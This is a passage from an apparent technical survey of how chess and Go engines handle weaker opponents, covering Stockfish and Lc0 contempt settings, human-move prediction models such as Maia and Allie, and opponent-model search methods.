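Most users would never change the setting, so the developers also had to choose a default for unknown opponents. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, settled on 20 centipawns after a discussion of 180 comments. This was the largest value tested that did not measurably weaken the engine against an equal opponent. In matches against the current version of Stockfish without contempt, values of 10, 15 and 20 passed the test and 25 failed.

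*Dev Builds » 20181119-0847* (Vizvezdenec, 2018) applied the same principle to raise the default contempt from 21 to 24. In 40,000 games at each setting against Stockfish 9, the higher one produced 272 more wins and 212 more losses. The net effect was too small to measure, but the results show that contempt trades draws for decisive games.

Meanwhile, Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, had made contempt dynamic:

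contempt = x + y × evaluation.

Here x is the user's setting, by then 18 centipawns by default, and the second term runs from −20 when Stockfish is losing by two pawns or more to +20 when it is winning by as much. Total contempt therefore ranged from −2 to 38 centipawns by default. The second term does not depend on the opponent's strength. It makes Stockfish keep the tension when it is ahead and accept a draw more readily when it is behind, and it was adopted because Stockfish with this term beat the previous version, an equal opponent.

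Contempt also distorted the evaluations people saw when they used Stockfish to study a position. Uski complained that after 1.e4, White's most common first move, the engine now rated Black as slightly better (*New Stockfish contempt*). The bonus had gone to Black because it was Black's turn. In April 2018, syzygy1 added a separate contempt setting for analysis, with the choices Both, Off, White and Black (*Dev Builds » 20180418-1549*). Birchfield was still objecting in 2021 that the default inflated evaluations by 24 centipawns on sites such as Lichess, where users couldn't switch it off. Another forum member replied that Lichess could have set it to zero.

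By June 2021, Stockfish had moved to a neural network for its evaluation, and the contempt option worked only with the older, hand-written evaluation. Nicolet removed the option that month, explaining in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021) that the team had tried hard to make contempt work with the network but "nothing really worked". The dynamic term stayed, under the name "trend". The removal did not weaken Stockfish in tests totalling about 118,000 games, but those tests measured its play against an equally strong opponent, where nobody expected contempt to help.

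It is less clear than it first seemed why the network made contempt hard to keep. In the thread with Birchfield, syzygy argued that the network outputs a single score, so contempt could no longer add a larger bonus to the middlegame score than to the endgame score. A network could instead take the opponent's relative strength as an input, but it would have to learn from games between unequal engines, and syzygy expected the training to be very messy. A few hours later syzygy withdrew the claim that contempt and the network were incompatible. Apart from rounding, the old method gives the same result as averaging the two scores and then adding a bonus that shrinks as pieces disappear, and a program can add such a bonus to a network's output too. Others pointed out that Komodo Dragon, which also uses a neural evaluation, still had working contempt. Someone had already tried a version of this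 in Stockfish without a clear effect. The developers removed the option because the attempts to keep it gained nothing, and none of their explanations accounts for why those attempts failed.

Stockfish still adjusts its evaluation from one stage of the search to the next. *Rating CEDR=3555* (2022), which reproduces a Stockfish change note, describes simpler formulas for two terms, "trend" and "optimism". The user cannot give either term information about who the opponent is.

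### Shifting the chances of a win, a draw and a loss

BubbaTough, who worked on the engine Hannibal, had blamed the trouble with contempt on first combining the chances of winning and drawing into one number. An engine that kept separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss could weigh the extra risk of losing against the extra chance of winning.

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, has had a win-draw-loss estimate since 2019. Its developers first tried changing the draw score, in March 2020, but they reported that this had little effect on the openings the engine chose. The version released in July 2023 takes an Elo difference from the user and uses it to adjust the win-draw-loss estimate itself.

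The method treats the outcome of a game as a random quantity with a mean μ and a spread s. A value above +1 is a win, a value below −1 is a loss, and anything between is a draw. If the quantity follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the chances of winning and losing are

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s)) and L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s)).

The network supplies W and L, so the engine works backwards:

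a = ln(1/L − 1), b = ln(1/W − 1),

s = 2 / (a + b), μ = (a − b) / (a + b).

The mean μ measures which side stands better, and it fits the scale Lc0 now uses for evaluations, where +1 means a 50% chance of winning. The spread s measures how open the result is. A position that neither side can win and one that either side can win may both have μ = 0, but the second has a larger s.

Contempt raises μ for the stronger side, and raises it more in open positions. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* reports a formula that an Lc0 developer said was behind the contempt feature. Ajedrecista's *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* writes the formula as {2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]}², which is s². On that reading, the engine adds s² to μ, multiplied by a constant that depends on the Elo difference.

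Take two positions that are level between equals, and let the constant be 0.5:

| | Sharp position | Quiet position |
|---|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss between equals | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 |
| Spread s | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Shift in μ (0.5 × s²) | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Win / draw / loss after the shift | 0.26 / 0.59 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.90 / 0.04 |
| Expected score after the shift | 0.56 | 0.51 |

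For the sharp position, a and b are both ln(1/0.20 − 1) = ln 4 = 1.386, so s = 2/2.773 = 0.72. Adding 0.26 to the mean gives W = 1/(1 + e^(0.74/0.72)), or about 0.26. The expected score is W plus half the chance of a draw.

Without contempt, the engine has no reason to prefer either position, but with it the engine picks the sharp one, where a stronger player has more chances to win. The square makes this preference much stronger. If both means moved by the same 0.26, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.54.

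The same formula discourages exchanges, even though it contains no rule about them. ChessEngineLab measured s² at 0.31 in a level position and 0.16 after removing the queens and rooks. With the constant at 0.5, the stronger side's expected score falls from about 0.53 before the exchange to 0.51 after it. Stockfish's developers had to program this decrease by hand. Lc0 gets it from its network's estimate of how likely a draw is, which also covers the case that troubled Crafty's author, a position full of pieces in which neither side can make progress.

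### Settings and search length

The two main numbers the user enters are the rating of the stronger or active side and the contempt, which is the difference between the two players' ratings. Lc0 uses the rating to estimate how accurately the players will play, and therefore how often they will draw. Both numbers refer to fast games, and Lc0's guidance is to add 50 points to the rating for each doubling of the thinking time.

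| Use | Rating | Contempt | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a game | White's rating | White's rating minus Black's | Displayed evaluation includes contempt |
| Preparing an opening | User's rating | User's advantage | Contempt scaled down by half; displayed evaluation leaves it out |
| Knight odds, July 2023 | 2700 | 250 | Displayed evaluation includes contempt |
| Knight odds, early 2024 | 3300 | 450 | Contempt capped at 2,000; s capped at 2.5 |

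In a game at knight odds, the engine starts without one of its knights. The later values come from Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, written after its knight-odds program had played more than 1,800 matches. The change from 250 to 450 in half a year suggests that the developers tuned the number based on results, since no rating table shows how much weaker a person is than an engine playing without a knight. The engine can also store a separate value for each named opponent, or take the rating difference from the chess interface, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*.

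Lc0's developers advise letting the search run for at least 10,000 nodes, because contempt does not change the move prior. A sharp move with a low prior gets few simulations at first, and the shifted estimates can make the search favor it only after the search has reached the positions that follow it. With a short search, the engine therefore plays much as it would without contempt.

In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) set up a 2700-rated player with White against an imaginary 2300-rated player who likes the Semi-Slav, a solid defence. After a longer search, Lc0 suggested an early advance of the pawn in front of White's king's knight (5.g4), a move almost nobody plays there. Sadler warns against checking such ideas with Stockfish or Komodo, because those engines don't assume the opponent is weaker and so try to steer the game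 towards a slightly worse endgame that they can hold.

### When the number is too high

In January 2023, Lc0's developers entered an early version of this contempt in a TCEC event with many weak engines. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 24 kicks off with Lc0 winning the Cup* describes how Lc0 gave up a piece and a pawn for nothing in the first round and lost to a weak engine called Cheese. The same thing happened in the second round against another weak engine, Drofa. Lc0's play against strong engines was unaffected, and it finished third, one point behind the winner, a gap equal to the half-points it dropped in those two rounds.

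*Cheese* (Engler, 2023) explains why Lc0 made senseless sacrifices. Lc0 used 60% of the 660-point rating gap, and the shifted estimates then gave it an 80% chance of winning at the end of the prepared opening. The estimate was still 80% after several sacrifices, so the search no longer favored moves that kept its pieces.

The formula can produce this kind of error by itself. Suppose the engine can choose between the quiet position in the earlier example and a messy one in which it has lost material, with W = 0.15 and L = 0.35. Between equals, the messy position has an expected score of 0.40. With the constant at 0.5, that rises to 0.48, and the engine still prefers the quiet position, which scores 0.51. With the constant at 2, the messy position scores 0.70 and the quiet one 0.53, so the engine prefers the messy position because its large spread increases its score by enough to outweigh the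 lost material.

H. G. Muller replied to Engler that contempt should never encourage an engine to give material away. He argued that a bigger advantage is better than a smaller one against any opponent, however weak, and that contempt should only discourage the engine from simplifying positions it isn't yet winning. Muller's rule would have prevented the loss to Cheese, and it is safer than Lc0's method. But it would also forbid some sound gambits against weak players, and so give up some wins.

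The developers responded by capping the difference at 420 Elo points, and told Sadler that even 400 was close to the limit of what was reasonable. Sadler had arrived at 400 by accident, because one setting halved the contempt and a bug in Lc0 doubled it for ratings below 2800. One of Sadler's readers lowered the stronger player's rating to 1800 or 2200 and found that Lc0 advanced its king up the board between moves 5 and 8. Lc0 version 0.31 later brought the engine's rating model closer to human ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*.

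Leela Chess Zero's developers turn contempt off against an equal opponent. The settings they list for one TCEC season put contempt at 60% strength in the earlier stages and at zero in the Superfinal, the match between the top two engines.

### Which mistakes the opponent makes

Contempt corrects the engine's estimate of the result, but the search still picks the opponent's replies the same way it picks the engine's own moves, so Lc0 gives no credit for a trap that it would avoid. A longer search can even make the engine play worse in odds games, because it finds more good replies that a human opponent would have missed. Kaufman's *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* reports a later change to the search, called search-contempt, that addresses this.

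A rating difference also doesn't show where the weaker player goes wrong, so programmers have guessed. Komodo's documentation, quoted in *New Houdini*, describes contempt as discouraging exchanges of pieces, so that the opponent has more chances to go wrong in a full middlegame. In Houdini 1.5, according to Critter's author, contempt encouraged exchanges, in the hope of outplaying the opponent in the endgame. Either approach can be right, depending on the opponent. Sadler makes a similar point about the assumption in Lc0 that a weaker opponent calls for wilder play, which he says depends on the strengths of both players. The engine can't distinguish a 2300 player who calculates well but handles endgames badly from one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so it will choose the same move against both.

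## Predicting the moves of weaker players

To predict a weaker opponent's mistakes, an engine needs a model of human play that estimates how likely players at a given rating are to make each move.

### Learning from the moves people play

Developers build such a model by behaviour cloning, as Carroll and colleagues did for Overcooked. The network can be of the same kind as AlphaZero's, but it learns from human games instead of self-play. In the recent versions, the network receives the position and both players' ratings, and gives every move a probability p. Training lowers the average of

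−ln p(the move the person played).

This penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the person's move a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The network gets no bonus for predicting good moves. If players rated 1100 usually overlook a certain attack on their queen, the network does best by predicting that they will overlook it.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia, a set of nine networks trained on Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each was trained on 12 million games between players in its band, so choosing a network replaces giving the model a rating as input. The networks also receive the last six moves by each player, which raises their accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

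The main test is move match, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played. No model can reach 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. Maia-1100 peaked at 50.8% and Maia-1900 at 52.9%, each on players in or near its own rating band.

### Why strong engines predict weak players badly

Chess sites usually create weaker opponents by limiting how far an engine looks ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, which matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100. The version that looked furthest ahead was the best predictor even for fairly weak players, although it played far better than they did.

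A strong chess engine chooses the same moves as people mainly when they play well, which weak players do less often. Shortening the engine's search causes it to make more mistakes, but they differ from the ones people make. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, compares the resulting play to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added.

Stopping self-play early doesn't produce a good predictor of weaker players' moves either. Of eight versions of Lc0's network from different stages of training, the strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, but a weaker one matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A half-trained network has weaknesses that don't correspond to any level of human skill.

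Maia's success shows that weak players' mistakes are partly predictable. If their mistakes were random, no network could specialise in players rated 1100. CSSLab reports that even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

Maia predicts human moves without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search of only ten simulations, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search corrected human mistakes that the network had rightly predicted.

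### From nine networks to one

Maia's nine networks learned separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent across rating levels. They may predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next will blunder, and players at the level after that will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' rating categories. The opponent's rating matters because people may play more cautiously against someone stronger. Games between players far apart in rating are rare, so the researchers made them a larger share of the training data.

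Tang and colleagues tested coherence by counting the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating. It did so in 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. That is a large improvement, but in most positions Maia-2's predicted probability still fell at some point between beginner and expert.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that predicts the next move from the two players' ratings and all the moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the preceding text. It learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie also predicts the result, how long a person would think, and when a person would resign.

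Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, goes back to reading the board, with one input for each of the 64 squares, and also sees the previous seven positions. Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from blitz games:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 | 51.6% |
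| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175,000 | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 | 55.4% |
| Allie without search | 355 | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 | 57.1% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on slower games and uses only the current position. Maia-3's lead over Allie is more informative, since both were trained on blitz games and use earlier moves.

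### Turning a rating into an input

A network needs a player's rating as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns to interpret. Maia-2 has a separate embedding for each rating category, so it treats all players above 2000 alike. If every possible rating had its own embedding, each would be trained on too few games, and the network would have no built-in indication that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same.

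Maia-3 learns just two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for a rating of 5000. It represents a rating k by blending them:

e(k) = w × e(weak) + (1 − w) × e(strong), with w = (5000 − k) / 5000.

The network represents a 1500 player as a blend of 70% weak and 30% strong, and a 1600 player as 68% weak and 32% strong, so similar ratings give similar inputs. The weak endpoint is a rating of 0 and the strong endpoint is 5000. No human has either rating, so the network learns the endpoints only through the blends. It attaches both players' blends to every square of the board. Later layers can respond to them in complicated ways, so a small change in rating can still change the predicted move. Allie uses the same method with endpoints of 500 and 3000.

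### Why the most common move is too good

A model can predict weak players' moves well and still play better than they do. Suppose ten weak players face each of two positions, and every mistake lowers the player's winning probability by 10 percentage points. Their mistakes are scattered in the first position, but half of the players make the same mistake in the second.

| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
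|---|---|---|
| Players who find the sound move | 4 | 4 |
| Players who make the most common mistake | 1 | 5 |
| Players who make other mistakes | 5 | 1 |
| Players' average loss | 6 points | 6 points |
| Loss if a model always plays the most common move | 0 points | 10 points |

In the first position, more players choose the sound move than any other, though most still miss it, so the model plays it every time. In the second, the model always makes the shared mistake and does worse than the players. If positions of the first kind are three times as common as those of the second, the model loses 2.5 points a move on average while the players lose 6, so it is much stronger than the people it learned from.

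*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing Maia-1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that choosing the likeliest moves can make a model stronger than the players it imitates, and tests this on chess. The Kempner Institute's summary of the work, also titled *Transcendence*, reports that models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 surpassed those limits, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not.

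The obvious remedy is to pick each move with its predicted probability. In both positions above, the model would then make a mistake six times in ten, as the players do. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 gives results between this and always picking the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. In the first position, the sound move's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 0.73.

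### How strong is Maia-1100?

All the available figures put Maia-1100 well above 1100, but by different amounts. Its Lichess ratings are 1446 in blitz, 1502 in rapid and 1582 in classical, which has the longest games of the three. These ratings change a little with every rated game. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 1600, which is close only to its classical rating.

Zhang and colleagues measured a smaller gap. In their blitz games, Maia performed like a 1251 player against opponents rated around 1100. By the Elo formula, it scored about 70%, whereas a 1446 player would be expected to score 88%. The two ratings needn't agree, because theirs comes from one group of opponents and the Lichess rating comes from a much wider range. By either measure, an agent tested against Maia-1100 faces a stronger opponent than a typical 1100 player.

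### Playing at the opponent's level

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Allie plays at its opponent's level. Over several weeks, their programs played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. The researchers grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands, calculated each program's performance rating from its scores, and compared that with the opponents' average rating. The average difference is the skill calibration error.

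Allie was set to its opponent's rating and chose moves at random, weighted by their predicted probability. Two other versions added a tree search that used Allie's own predictions of human moves and results. One ran 50 simulations on every move. The other averaged 50 per move, but set the number for each move in proportion to the time Allie predicted a person would spend on it.

| Program | Skill calibration error | Performance against 1100 players | Performance against 2500 players |
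|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations a move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie is much too weak to match the strongest players. This is probably because it picks moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, so small errors in those predictions can lead to blunders. An extra 1% chance of a blunder on each move gives a 33% chance of at least one extra blunder over 40 moves. One opponent rated 2038 complained that Allie suddenly gave up a piece, in what looked like a bad sacrifice rather than a missed tactic. Search removes many such moves, and removes more when Allie searches longer in positions where people think longer.

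Allie with adaptive search was the best match on average, but it was nearly 100 points too strong against 1100-rated players. Allie without search was the closest match at that level, at about 34 points too strong, which makes it a better stand-in for a beginner.

Adding search made Maia match human moves less often, but Allie matched 55.9% of moves with search and 55.7% without. Allie's search method penalises moving away from the predicted human moves.

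### Four ways to judge a human model

Move match is easy to understand, but it depends only on the model's first choice. In the earlier position with scattered mistakes, model A might give the sound move a probability of 0.40 and each of the six mistakes 0.10, while model B gives the sound move 0.94 and each mistake 0.01. Both models have the sound move as their first choice, so both match 40% of the players' moves, even though model B gives the mistakes a combined probability of only 0.06.

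Models A and B differ in the probability p they give to the moves players actually made. The average of −ln p is 1.75 for model A and 2.79 for model B, and lower is better. Researchers often report e raised to that average, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing between. It is 5.7 for model A and 16.3 for model B. Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best earlier model, so its improvement goes beyond the moves it ranks first.

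Blunder rate is a third measure. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A tester can have the model choose moves in recorded positions and compare its blunder rate with the players' rate. In the example, model A blunders 60% of the time and model B 6% when each samples moves from its own probabilities.

The fourth measure is playing strength in complete games, as in the Allie study. It reveals errors that build up over a game, but it can't establish human likeness by itself, because a weakened Stockfish can win half its games against a club player without making that player's mistakes.

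Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times. It would have resigned in 86% of the positions where a person resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person played on.

Measures of how closely a model imitates a player can conflict. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions. Adding search reduced move match from 45.5% to 26.3%, but it brought the overall mix of moves closer to each champion's, lowering a measure of the difference from 0.141 to 0.101. That measure sorts moves into a coarse 15 × 15 grid, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may just have smoothed the distribution. Because move match fell so much, the result is weak evidence that search makes a model more like a particular person.

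### When engine search improves the prediction

Very strong players calculate many moves ahead, so an engine's calculations may help to predict them. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested this by adding a small network to Maia-3. Maia-3 lists its 16 likeliest moves, Stockfish scores them, and the small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson also trained two smaller versions that were identical except that only one received the engine scores. The table shows how much the average of −ln p fell:

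| Player's rating | Full Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Effect of engine scores in the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | not tested |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | not tested |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 9.6% |

The data can't show whether the apparent jump in the value of search at 2800 is real. Carlson had engine scores for all the positions above 2800, but between 2500 and 2800 only for those from the slower rapid games. About 97% of the test positions between 2700 and 2800 came from blitz, where Matilda had no engine scores to use, so the small gain there doesn't show whether search would have helped.

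The paired test is good evidence that adding Stockfish's scores improves Maia-3's predictions for players rated above 2800. The largest improvement, 41%, came when the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed tactically and the player found Stockfish's top-ranked move instead. When the player chose a move other than Stockfish's top-ranked one, the scores made the prediction slightly worse. The method may therefore work less well for weak players, who deviate from the engine much more often.

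Some evidence about less skilled players comes from Go, where Carlson replaced Maia-3 with KataGo's human-imitation network and Stockfish with KataGo's search. The network, released in 2024, predicts moves from an amateur's rank or, for professionals, the year of the game. The search scores improved predictions by about 2% for professionals and by almost nothing for strong amateurs. Part of this difference may arise because the amateurs' positions received a search that used less compute and scored only about a third of the candidate moves.

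### What a model set to low skill still contains

When Maia-2 is set to a low rating and blunders, it may have failed to detect the threat, or detected it and predicted that the player would miss it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict facts about the board from the numbers inside the network. The 172 facts included whether a particular piece was under threat. The probes were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

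The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns those internal numbers into move probabilities, to output the best move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only at the highest setting gave most of the same gain at lower settings. The last layer just computes weighted sums and can't calculate tactics, so most of the information needed to find the best move must already have been in the internal numbers.

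This is strong evidence for the chosen positions, but Maia-2 can solve those at a high setting. The result doesn't show that the low setting retains everything. Tang and colleagues had found that the overall internal evaluation of the position changes with the rating, while facts that don't depend on skill stay the same.

The finding limits what we can learn about people from a model of human play. Maia-2 at a rating of 1100 may predict an 1100 player's mistake while still having the knowledge the player lacks, so a teacher can't infer what the player understands from the network's internal state. Jiao and colleagues also point out that someone who judges a model only by its weak play may underestimate what it can do.

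### Time pressure, individual players and rare positions

The standard tests leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because people then play almost at random. Maia-3's training data leaves them out too. The published accuracy therefore doesn't apply to the last seconds of a blitz game, where a model trained this way will probably expect too few blunders. Models also have less data to learn from in slow games, because most online games are fast.

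Players with the same rating also differ from one another. Sogliuzzo and colleagues explain that Maia4All, an extension of Maia-2, starts from players whose style resembles the new person's and can adapt to that person from as few as 20 of their games. Carlson gave each player a short personal embedding, which started to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. The embedding helped more with weaker players, reducing the average of −ln p by 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250 and by 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500.

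Predictions also become less reliable where training games are scarce. The Maia Chess website gives its current model's rating range as 600 to 2600. Maia-3 accepts higher ratings, but games above 2600 made up no more of its training data in total than a single 100-point band. When Carlson raised the rating from 2400 to 3200 in one test position, the probability of Maia-3's top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the training data can't support.

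Unusual positions cause similar trouble at any rating. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie positions from games played with random moves. When the king was in check, Allie's first choice was legal 96.6% of the time, compared with 100% in human games. Choosing a legal move is easier than predicting a person's mistake, so unusual positions probably harm Allie's predictions more. This matters for an engine that uses a human model to choose its moves, because the engine may steer the game into positions that people rarely reach.

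## Choosing moves against an opponent expected to make mistakes

A model of human play can tell an engine how likely a mistake is, but the engine also needs a way to act on that information. Suppose it has to choose between two moves, with results on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). Move A is worth 0.30 for certain. Move B is worth 0 if the opponent finds the one reply that refutes it, and 0.90 otherwise. If the opponent finds the refutation with probability p, B is worth

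0.90 × (1 − p),

which is more than 0.30 whenever p is below two thirds. Against someone who finds the refutation half the time, B is worth 0.45.

Once an ordinary search has found the refutation of B, it always picks A. Minimax scores B at 0 because it assumes the best reply. Monte Carlo tree search may favour B at first, but it sends more and more of its simulations through the refutation, so B's average falls towards 0. Contempt doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change how the search chooses the opponent's replies.

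The engine doesn't need to know p exactly, because it chooses B whenever its estimate is below two thirds. But if it estimates p at 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, it chooses B and gets 0.09 instead of 0.30.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the Leela programs that play odds games on Lichess, gave a real example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Brunetti, 2024). Black was losing and could either give up a rook or move the king, which would let White force checkmate with a sacrifice. Brunetti objected that Black was lost either way, and that only the king move risked an immediate mate. Kaufman replied that White would certainly take the rook but even a grandmaster might miss the mate, and a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

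### Early searches for fallible opponents

Programmers had this idea long before they had good models of human play. Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, replaced the opponent's best reply with an average over all the replies. Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a thesis on searching with opponent models, explains their formula. It ranks the replies from best to worst and gives the reply of rank r a probability proportional to

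(1 − s)^(r − 1),

where s, between 0 and 1, is the opponent's playing strength. At s = 1 the opponent always finds the best reply, and near 0 every reply is about equally likely.

If move B allows two replies, the refutation has a probability of 1 / (2 − s), so B is the better choice when s is below 0.5. But that probability never drops below a half, however well hidden the refutation is. Donkers makes the same objection more generally, noting that the formula uses a reply's rank and ignores how difficult the position is. Donkers also points out that the ranking already allows for the opponent's later mistakes, so the modelled opponent knows which mistakes lie ahead but still makes them.

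Reibman and Ballard report that in particular situations their method gained at least as much as searching one ply deeper (a ply is one move by one side). Donkers describes an older, less encouraging experiment from 1970, in which Slagle and Dixon gave a bonus to positions that offered a player several good moves. In the board game kalah, this method beat ordinary minimax by an average of 0.21 stones, while searching one ply deeper beat it by 1.61.

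A safer method from the early 1990s considers the opponent's likely mistakes only to break ties. Jansen studied a chess endgame in which the program had the losing side but could look up perfect play in a database. When several moves were equally good against a perfect opponent, one of Jansen's methods chose the move that left the opponent the smallest share of correct replies. It would prefer a position with 2 correct replies out of 20 to one with 10 out of 20. This method does no worse against perfect play, but it never chooses a move that is worse against a perfect opponent, however likely the actual opponent is to answer it wrongly. Jansen's other method could choose a slightly worse move, up to a fixed limit, if the opponent was likely enough to go wrong.

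### The cost of a wrong model

Two groups independently invented opponent-model search in 1993: Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in Maastricht, and Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa. A program using this method has two evaluation functions, its own and one it attributes to the opponent. It predicts the opponent's reply with the attributed function, then scores the result with its own.

In an example from Donkers, the program wants a high number and the opponent a low one. A safe move gives the program 7. Another move allows two replies:

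| Reply | Program's evaluation | Opponent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 6 |
| Right | 6 | 7 |

Minimax chooses the safe move, worth 7, because it assumes the opponent would answer the risky move by going right, which leaves the program with 6. Opponent-model search chooses the risky move. The opponent's own evaluation scores left at 6 and right at 7, and the opponent picks the move with the lower score, so the search predicts that it will go left, which gives the program 8. Compared with the safe move, the risky move gains the program 1 if this prediction is right and loses it 1 if the opponent evaluates positions as the program does. The risky move therefore has the higher expected value only if the prediction is right more than half the time.

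*Opponent Models in Games* (Donkers and van den Herik, 2004) describes another danger, which remains even when a program models its opponent perfectly. Suppose the program evaluates a losing position as winning for itself, while the opponent evaluates it correctly. A program using minimax expects the opponent to avoid that position, so it doesn't count on reaching it. A program using opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will go there, mistakes this for a blunder, and steers towards the position. More accurate predictions of the opponent can therefore increase the harm from the program's own evaluation errors.

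Donkers tested the method in a chess endgame and in the board games Lines of Action and bao, and concluded that its applicability was "clearly less than expected previously". The method requires knowing how the opponent evaluates every position, and this information was almost never available to programs of the time. A later version treats the opponent as a random mixture of several types, which tolerates more uncertainty but takes much more computation. Models such as Maia now predict people's moves well, but an engine that uses them can still make misjudgements of its own.

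### Giving one side more search in training

An engine can also learn about mistakes from self-play if the two copies are unequal. In *KataGo new run*, KataGo's author, under the forum name lightvector, describes one way to do this. In a small share of training games, one copy runs up to eight times as many simulations per move as the other, which starts with extra stones or points to compensate. A new input to the network indicates which side it is playing.

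The side with more search wins more often than expected from the position alone, especially when the position is complicated. The network therefore learns to complicate the game when playing the stronger side and to play solidly when playing the weaker one. In a handicap game, the finished program still searches both sides' replies as deeply as usual, and only the input differs. But its value estimate now predicts the result of play between a stronger and a weaker player, so the symmetry assumption no longer holds for that estimate.

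The change led KataGo to stop opening large-handicap games with invasions of all four corners, although it still favored that kind of move in even games. lightvector guesses that these invasions settle the position too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

This training can teach only general ways to use an advantage in search. Both sides use the same network, so if the stronger side finds a specific trap, the weaker side soon learns to avoid it. The weaker side is still a very strong player, and it doesn't make the mistakes people typically make.

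KataGo's author has since called the effect of this training pretty minor and judged that the program still plays handicap games too "honestly". The author suspects that top amateurs and professionals would do better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo is stronger in ordinary games. The author knows the program well, but this is a subjective judgement without hard data. For building a strong handicap program, the author advises starting with a better model of human play.

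### When every move looks lost

An engine that starts far behind has a more basic problem. If its chance of winning is close to zero after every move, it can hardly tell a good move from a bad one. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, addressed this in a program for Go on a small 9 × 9 board. SAI's network predicts the final lead in points, d, and a number β for how certain that prediction is. With x bonus points, its chance of winning is

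1 / (1 + e^(−β(d + x))).

With β = 0.5 and no bonus, SAI's chance of winning is about 2% after a move that leaves it 8 points behind and 5% after one that leaves it 6 behind. Adding 7 imaginary bonus points raises these chances to about 38% and 62%, so the search can easily identify the better move. SAI can also average its chances over a range of imaginary bonuses. At one setting, the range extends to the bonus that would bring the current position halfway to an even chance.

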